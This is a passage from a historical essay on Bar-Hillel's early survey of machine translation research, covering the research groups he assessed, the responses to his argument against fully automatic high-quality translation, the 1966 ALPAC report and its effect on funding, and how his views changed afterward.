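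The linguist Noam Chomsky persuaded Bar-Hillel that grammar needs a second kind of rule, the transformation, which rearranges or combines simple sentences. The MIT group hoped to turn this idea into a new mechanical procedure. Bar-Hillel doubted that it could do so soon, because nobody had a nearly complete transformational grammar of any language. Hutchins found virtually no trace of Chomsky's approach in machine translation research of the period, and the MIT project ended in 1965 after running into problems of meaning.

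Zellig Harris, Chomsky's former teacher, led a group at the University of Pennsylvania that wrote programs to analyze English. Bar-Hillel thought the programs were excellent but found Harris's theory confused. Harris had written that a sentence carries the same information as its transform, and he counted the passive as a transform of the active. Bar-Hillel pointed out that "Some number exceeds every number" is false, while its passive, "Every number is exceeded by some number", is true. This objection did not apply to the programs, because they did not use the theory.

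Ida Rhodes, at the National Bureau of Standards, made considerable progress with hardly any linguistic theory. She was a mathematician and experienced programmer whose native language was Russian. Her program went through a sentence once, from the first word, and rewrote part of its own instructions at each word. Harris's program and a rival one at Georgetown needed three passes. Bar-Hillel said that she had obtained old results by new and sometimes ingenious means, and that her approach would be easier to transfer to other languages. She had published nothing, so he based this on a few conversations in which she explained the program to him.

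Bar-Hillel's opinion of Rhodes held up fairly well. Hutchins says that the Harvard group adopted her method from 1959 and developed it for years, and that a later version led to a well-known program for analyzing sentences. The early results were often unsatisfactory, mainly because the program had to choose the most probable continuation at every step. Bar-Hillel had objected to the same kind of forced guess in the choice of words.

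### Intermediate languages

Supporters of an interlingua argued that it would reduce the number of programs needed. Translating directly between ten languages, in every direction, takes 10 × 9 = 90 programs. If all translations pass through an artificial language, each of the ten needs one program into it and one out of it, which makes 20. Bar-Hillel credited a recent book by Andrew Booth's group in London with pointing out that if one of the ten serves as the intermediate language, only the other nine need a pair of programs, which makes 18. The reduction is therefore a reason to use an intermediate language, but not to invent one.

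Others hoped that an unambiguous logical language would make translation simpler. As a logician, Bar-Hillel knew that putting an ordinary sentence into logical symbols is usually harder than translating it into another human language. He wrote that anyone who had taught a first course in logic could confirm this. The machine would also have to resolve every ambiguity before it could write anything.

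Bar-Hillel was less convincing when he argued that preparing one analysis of sentences for all target languages takes as much effort, "almost by definition," as preparing a separate one for each, because each language may need different distinctions. In his own example, a program translates the German *schreibt* by identifying it as the third person singular of *schreiben*, then looking up that verb and producing "writes" in English or *écrit* in French. The first step is the same for both languages, so at least some of the work can be shared.

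Bar-Hillel wanted somebody to test how much quality a translation loses by passing through a third language. He knew only of anecdotal evidence. Groups in Grenoble and Texas later built systems that came close to using an interlingua, but had moved away from them by the mid-1970s. According to Hutchins, this was partly because the intermediate form lost details of the original wording that would have helped in composing the translation.

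Bar-Hillel was hardest on the Cambridge Language Research Unit, led by Margaret Masterman. He was amazed at how many ideas it produced, but complained that they kept changing in meaning or giving way to new ones. He saw no evidence that any of them would lead to practical methods. That judgment covered one of the group's main ideas, a dictionary arranged like a thesaurus, even though he confessed that many hours of conversation had not made him understand it and declined to discuss it further.

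### The Soviet groups

Nearly all of the roughly ten groups in the Soviet Union were interested in intermediate languages. The most practical group, at the Institute of Precision Mechanics in Moscow, proposed using Russian as the intermediate language, which Bar-Hillel thought was the only version of the idea worth considering. In Leningrad, N. D. Andreyev planned an artificial language that would be an average of the world's languages, weighted by number of speakers. Bar-Hillel thought this combined the disadvantages of natural and artificial languages, and hoped that such an able group would find something better to do.

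Bar-Hillel found Soviet research much like American research. It had the same divisions between theorists and empiricists, and between those who wanted full automation and those who would accept partial automation. He guessed that Soviet scientists were somewhat ahead in analyzing language and somewhat behind in testing programs, since several groups had no computer and had to carry out the instructions by hand. Soviet scientists had studied about twenty languages and had programs for perhaps thirty pairs, but most of the programs were rudimentary. He suspected that some of this work was ordinary linguistics presented as machine translation, as was often the case in America.

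Hutchins, writing four decades later, also describes a similar mixture of empirical and theoretical work in the two countries. He gives Igor Melchuk more credit than Bar-Hillel does. Bar-Hillel could not see how Melchuk's interlingua would simplify anything, but it grew into a detailed model of language that records, for example, that wars "break out" and that one "lays" foundations.

### Georgetown

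Georgetown University had the largest American group, which was divided into four parts. One, led by Ariadne Lukjanow, claimed to translate Russian chemical texts automatically and well. Bar-Hillel called this claim "definitely false." Lukjanow's program sorted words into about 300 classes of meaning. He accepted that this would reduce ambiguity but thought that no classification could remove it entirely, for the reason he illustrated with the sentence about the pen.

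Bar-Hillel named two ways to test the group's program. An outside body could choose a large and varied set of chemical texts and compare the machine's translations with a qualified translator's, or the group could publish the whole program. Neither had happened. At a recent demonstration, the group had mostly used texts it had already worked into the program. On a text with less preparation, the output was sometimes ungrammatical, and his informant found one or two serious mistakes. In the 1959 report, he promised that within a week of receiving the program's details he would produce a chemical sentence it would fail to translate correctly. In 1960 he wrote that anybody who took the trouble could do this.

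The comparison with a human translator is the better test, because it measures average quality, which was Bar-Hillel's own standard. The choice of texts is still a problem. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual comparison of translation systems, calls in its subtitle for an end to evaluating on easy texts.

Bar-Hillel thought that Lukjanow's group might well have good methods for partly automatic translation, and that keeping them secret would waste other people's time and money. He preferred Michael Zarechnak's group at Georgetown, which claimed less, planned to use a post-editor and let anyone inspect the parts of its program that it had written up. The parts he could check seemed solid. Georgetown eventually adopted Zarechnak's method for its main system, and Hutchins records that Euratom, the European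 atomic energy agency, installed the system in 1963 and the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1964.

Georgetown worked on more sides of the problem than any other group in the United States or Britain, and Bar-Hillel urged every newcomer to study what it had done, including its failures. He also said that other groups were doing most of the same things, some of them perhaps better, and that Georgetown would be more useful to visitors if all four parts of the group were equally willing to explain their work.

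## How researchers answered, and what followed

Bar-Hillel himself gave the earliest account of how researchers reacted. In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) told a NATO summer school in Venice that his case against fully automatic, high-quality translation (FAHQT) had sometimes met "rather strong initial negative reactions." He said many people with several years in the field were now coming to accept it, though they might prefer more restrained wording. He did not name the objectors or give their reasons. Three months earlier, in the *Times Literary Supplement* article *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) had still counted himself among "a small but apparently growing minority."

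Erwin Reifler of the Seattle group wrote a historical outline of the field, in *Machine Language Translation*, no earlier than October 1959, several months after Bar-Hillel's 1959 report. It lists Bar-Hillel's Jerusalem group but does not mention the report. The omission is very weak evidence of anything, since Reifler was listing milestones and not debating prospects.

### Alt's assessment

Franz Alt worked at the National Bureau of Standards, where Ida Rhodes's project was based. In *The Outlook for Machine Translation*, Alt (1960) referred readers to Bar-Hillel for "a recent complete survey" and did not dispute any of it. Like Bar-Hillel, he thought it dangerous to accept undetected errors, and he considered human translation far better than anything in sight from machines. But he found it plausible that fully automatic translation of fair quality would be possible in a few years. He thought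 a really satisfactory system would take at least five years, by which time the world might have spent $50 million. On the prospects for resolving word meanings he had "no present opinion at all."

Alt was also more hopeful about cost. He assumed that translating one word would take 10,000 machine instructions. The fastest new computers could carry out about a million instructions a second, so they could translate about 100 words a second. At $1,000 an hour, that is about a third of a cent per word, compared with 1 cent for a human translator. He expected translation on computers already in use to cost about 15 cents per word, because the machine would spend most of its time reading through a dictionary on magnetic tape.

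Alt's calculation leaves out the cost of editing. Adding half a cent for it, Bar-Hillel's lowest likely figure, brings the total to five sixths of a cent, not counting the cost of typing or scanning the Russian text. Alt's saving therefore depended largely on whether the machine could do without an editor. That depended on the problem of meaning, on which Alt had no opinion.

### The main objections

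A fair objection is that Bar-Hillel attacked a goal many groups did not have. By Alt's account, some groups accepted a kind of pidgin English, some would print several meanings and let the reader choose, and some planned to have the machine work with an editor. One Georgetown project relied heavily on post-editing. Bar-Hillel knew that many groups had other goals. His argument about the pen applied fully only to groups that still wanted both full automation and high quality, such as Victor Yngve's at MIT.

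Others thought that occasional mistakes mattered little in practice. Michael Zarechnak, formerly of Georgetown, later directed Russian-English machine translation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Lehmann and Stachowitz (1971), in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, cite his report that American scientists readily understood even crude translations of Russian articles. At the National Physical Laboratory in England, 34 evaluators commented on 19 unedited machine-translated papers. Josselson (1971), in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*, reports that most judged them "mostly good enough, with a few obscurities." Both reports count against Bar-Hillel's doubt that scientists would accept anything worse than human translation, though they don't resolve his concern about smooth but mistaken output.

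Some of Bar-Hillel's information also dated quickly. He had visited the American groups in late 1958. By the time of Alt's paper, one of the four Georgetown subgroups had disbanded and another had moved to a private company. Bar-Hillel had found Harvard doing almost nothing but word-by-word translation, but by then it was working on grammatical analysis. Such changes affect his descriptions of the groups more than his general argument, and he had disclosed the largest gaps himself.

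The most serious objection to Bar-Hillel's survey is that it had not proved anything impossible. Yngve came to accept much of its diagnosis, and wrote in 1964 that work on machine translation had met "a semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would require a machine that could "understand" the text. But he also told the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which was advising the US government on the field, that he was convinced fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) quotes both statements. Yngve's position is easier to defend than Bar-Hillel's, since the example of the pen does not rule out future machines.

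### What became of the groups

Harry Josselson led the group at Wayne State University, whose announced statistical methods had puzzled Bar-Hillel. In a 1971 review, published in the same series as the 1960 survey, he returned to the groups Bar-Hillel had covered. Josselson called fully automatic high-quality translation "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible," and credited Bar-Hillel with pointing this out first. He also adopted the partnership of human and machine, but wanted the human to step in earlier and supply any word missing from the dictionary before the computer analyzed the sentence, because one missing word could ruin the whole analysis. He disagreed with Bar-Hillel about cost, arguing that it was premature even in 1971 to justify or dismiss machine translation on financial grounds, because costs fall only once a service is running.

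The field as a whole kept growing after the survey. Josselson counts 48 groups worldwide in 1962, and reports from as many as seventy over the decade. Many of the groups that Bar-Hillel had reviewed stopped or turned to other work:

| Group | After 1960 |
|---|---|
| Seattle | Stopped in 1962 |
| Michigan | Stopped in 1962, while working toward a program that could modify itself |
| National Bureau of Standards | Stopped in 1964 |
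| MIT | Stopped in 1965 |
| RAND | Broadened its work to general linguistics from about 1963 |
| Harvard | Moved to sentence analysis by 1960 and added mathematical models of language from 1964 |
| Birkbeck College, London | Continued into the mid-1960s, with more progress on word indexes for literary studies |
| Cambridge | Reported regularly until about 1965, then worked on rough English-French translation |
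| Milan | Continued until at least 1966; a group at the University of Georgia took up its theory |
| Ramo-Wooldridge (later Bunker-Ramo) | Built a working experimental program, and concluded that high quality was still not feasible |
| Georgetown | Supplied systems to Euratom and Oak Ridge; resumed research in 1965 |
| Wayne State | Still at work in 1971, on a system that combined human and machine steps |

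The groups also began to cooperate, as Bar-Hillel had urged in 1959. Wayne State organized four working conferences for federally funded groups between 1960 and 1965, on dictionaries, grammar codes, sentence analysis and meaning, partly to reduce duplicated work. Bar-Hillel's proposal for seminars may have played a part, since the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for his report, was one of the sponsors behind the idea. But Josselson traces the conferences only to the researchers and their sponsors, and to informal talks at a 1960 symposium in Los Angeles.

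### The forecast of commercial centers

In 1960 Bar-Hillel expected commercial translation centers to open within three to five years. The Itek Corporation opened one in New York, but Josselson quotes a report that it closed within a few months. Itek had told ALPAC that it planned to sell edited translations, so this was the kind of partnership between machine and human editor that Bar-Hillel had in mind.

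Machine translation lasted longer in public institutions, which did not have to make a profit. Oak Ridge delivered translations in a week, compared with four to six weeks from an outside agency, and found the cost competitive. From 1964, a Moscow institute translated the US patent office's weekly gazette into Russian.

The US Air Force ran a larger service at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where editors corrected the machine's output. Assessments of it conflict. According to Josselson, a 1965 evaluation found the translations comparable to standard human work for the division's purposes, competitive in cost, and often done in less than half the time. ALPAC put the cost at $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators, and the average wait at 109 days. It judged the work of the government's Joint Publications Research Service better and much cheaper, at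 $16 per 1,000 English words.

The Air Force figures include a measurement of editing costs, which Bar-Hillel had lacked. Editing and putting the pages back together accounted for 70 percent of the total cost. Seventy percent of ALPAC's $36 is about $25, or three quarters of the price of a contract translation. Bar-Hillel had guessed at least half for editing alone.

### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation. All three agencies had paid for research in the field. The academy appointed ALPAC in April 1964, with John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chairman. Its members included Anthony Oettinger of Harvard and David Hays of RAND, who had both led work that Bar-Hillel reviewed.

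ALPAC defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had translated general scientific text by machine, and no such translation was "in immediate prospect." In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown had to edit its machine output, and the edited text took slightly longer and cost more to produce than an ordinary translation.

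The committee also cited a reading test on Russian papers that the Air Force system had translated. The percentages compare readers of the machine's output with readers of human translations:

| Text | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

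Editing the machine's output helped, but it barely improved comprehension in the earth sciences. In another experiment, editing took as long as translating from scratch.

ALPAC then asked whether anyone needed more translation, and found "no emergency." About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and over ten years it had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research.

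The committee was more favorable to machine aids for human translators. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each document with their German equivalents. In a small experiment, translators without the list took 66 percent longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

ALPAC thought it wise to continue research "in the name of science," though not because it expected practical translation soon, and Pierce proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. But Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless.

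Critics said the committee had relied on old evidence. Josselson cites Friedrich Krollmann, director of the Mannheim agency that ALPAC had praised, who objected that the committee had judged output from 1964 when better was available, and that only six of the report's 124 pages dealt with the state of machine translation. Zbigniew Pankowicz, who managed Air Force research in the field, accused the committee of concealing favorable data. A group of government research administrators denied that there was a surplus of translators. Many of these critics worked in machine translation or funded it, but their motives don't affect whether the evidence was out of date.

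### Whether the survey led to ALPAC

The survey probably had some influence on ALPAC. Oettinger and Hays can hardly have missed a survey that judged their own work, and the committee wrote of "fully automatic high-quality machine translation," which is almost exactly Bar-Hillel's phrase. But the survey's earlier date and similar conclusion don't show that it caused the cuts. Hutchins (1999), in *Retrospect and prospect in computer-based translation*, says only that ALPAC's writers "agreed with this diagnosis."

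The ALPAC report's chapter on the state of machine translation does not mention Bar-Hillel. It relies on samples of output, a reading test and testimony from people in the field, and it quotes Yngve on the need for machines to understand what they translate. Josselson attributes the committee's creation to industry's exaggerated advertising and the unusual amount of public money going into language research. The report appeared six years after the survey, and the number of research groups rose for at least the first two of those years.

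Bar-Hillel objected that machines lacked knowledge, whereas ALPAC objected mainly that machine translation cost too much and met no need. ALPAC's objection also counts against the human-machine partnership he had recommended, since he had expected it to save bilingual labor and the committee found that labor plentiful. His survey probably made doubts about full automation more respectable, but there is no good evidence that it caused the loss of funding.

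### Bar-Hillel's later views

By 1962 Bar-Hillel had become more pessimistic about both full automation and partnership between humans and machines. He wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators," even for scientific texts. His new example was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons." An expert usually knows whether the protons are slow too, but the grammar does not show it.

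Bar-Hillel still thought that a machine and an editor together could roughly match a human translator, and occasionally do better, because the rough output might suggest a reading the translator would overlook. But he wrote that no such arrangement was economically feasible, or likely to be soon, unless people gave much more thought to making it efficient. In effect, he withdrew his forecast of commercial centers. He also gave up most of his hopes for the print reader, because it could not correct misprints or tell a full stop from a decimal point as a typist could. ALPAC later found that typing was a very minor part of the Air Force's costs.

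He also calculated the effect on readers. He assumed that a translator needs two hours for a page and charges £2, and that a machine takes a minute for the same price. If 100 scientists each take six minutes to read the human version and twelve to read the machine's, the machine saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading. With fewer than 20 readers, it would save time overall. The result also depends on his guess that machine output takes twice as long to read. ALPAC's reading test suggests it takes about a fifth or a quarter longer, which would reduce the extra reading to between two and three hours, although the readers of machine output in that test also understood less.

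Bar-Hillel changed his mind most about learning machines, which he had declined to judge in 1960. In April 1962 he called speculation about them premature at best, and in the Venice lectures that July he declared high-quality translation by learning machines "still-born." The best-known learning program of the time played checkers, but its programmer had given it the rules and a set of strategies, and training only changed how it ranked the strategies. Nobody had shown that a machine could discover rules for itself, let alone the rules of a language.

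Bar-Hillel estimated that children learn the grammar of their language from a few hundred thousand utterances at most. He attributed this to an inborn capacity for language that computers did not have and that nobody knew how to build. If he was right about children, a machine without that capacity could not learn grammar from so few examples, but it might still learn from many more, as later systems did. However, he limited his claim to learning machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles."

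Good translation, Bar-Hillel said, requires command of both languages, general knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence. A decade earlier he had expected computers to master the languages, and had hoped that clues in the text might partly make up for the knowledge they lacked. Now he doubted that existing methods could handle even the grammar, because each improvement required a vast number of new rules. One of the best programs had recently taken twelve minutes and about $100 to analyze a 35-word sentence. A later version took about a minute, but it still produced several analyses, from which an editor or another program had to choose.

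Bar-Hillel still favored direct translation over translation through an intermediate language, but he found a better argument for it. He returned to the example of ten languages and assumed 100 person-years of work per program. Translating directly between every pair would require 90 programs and 9,000 person-years. Using one of the ten as the intermediate language would require 18 programs, which would take 3,600 person-years even if each got twice the work to protect quality. He argued, however, that the 90 direct programs would not each take 100 person-years, because people would learn from the earlier ones. He gave no firm figures, but the average would have to fall below 40 for direct translation to take less work. His more practical point was that a direct system could start translating after 100 person-years, while an indirect one would need 400.

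Bar-Hillel told the Venice audience that most current research was a waste of money and talent. He accepted that machines could help human translators in many ways, though nobody had yet shown that any such aid would be worth its cost. He thought the main benefit so far was the new interest in how language works.

About nine years later the Air Force paid for a study of whether FAHQT, as Bar-Hillel had defined it, was a reasonable goal for research. He took part, and at one of its conferences he summarized the improvements in quality, speed and cost that he thought possible in the foreseeable future. The twenty consultants held a wide range of opinions. Lehmann and Stachowitz recommended supporting research, arguing that "quality translations can be achieved in the near future."
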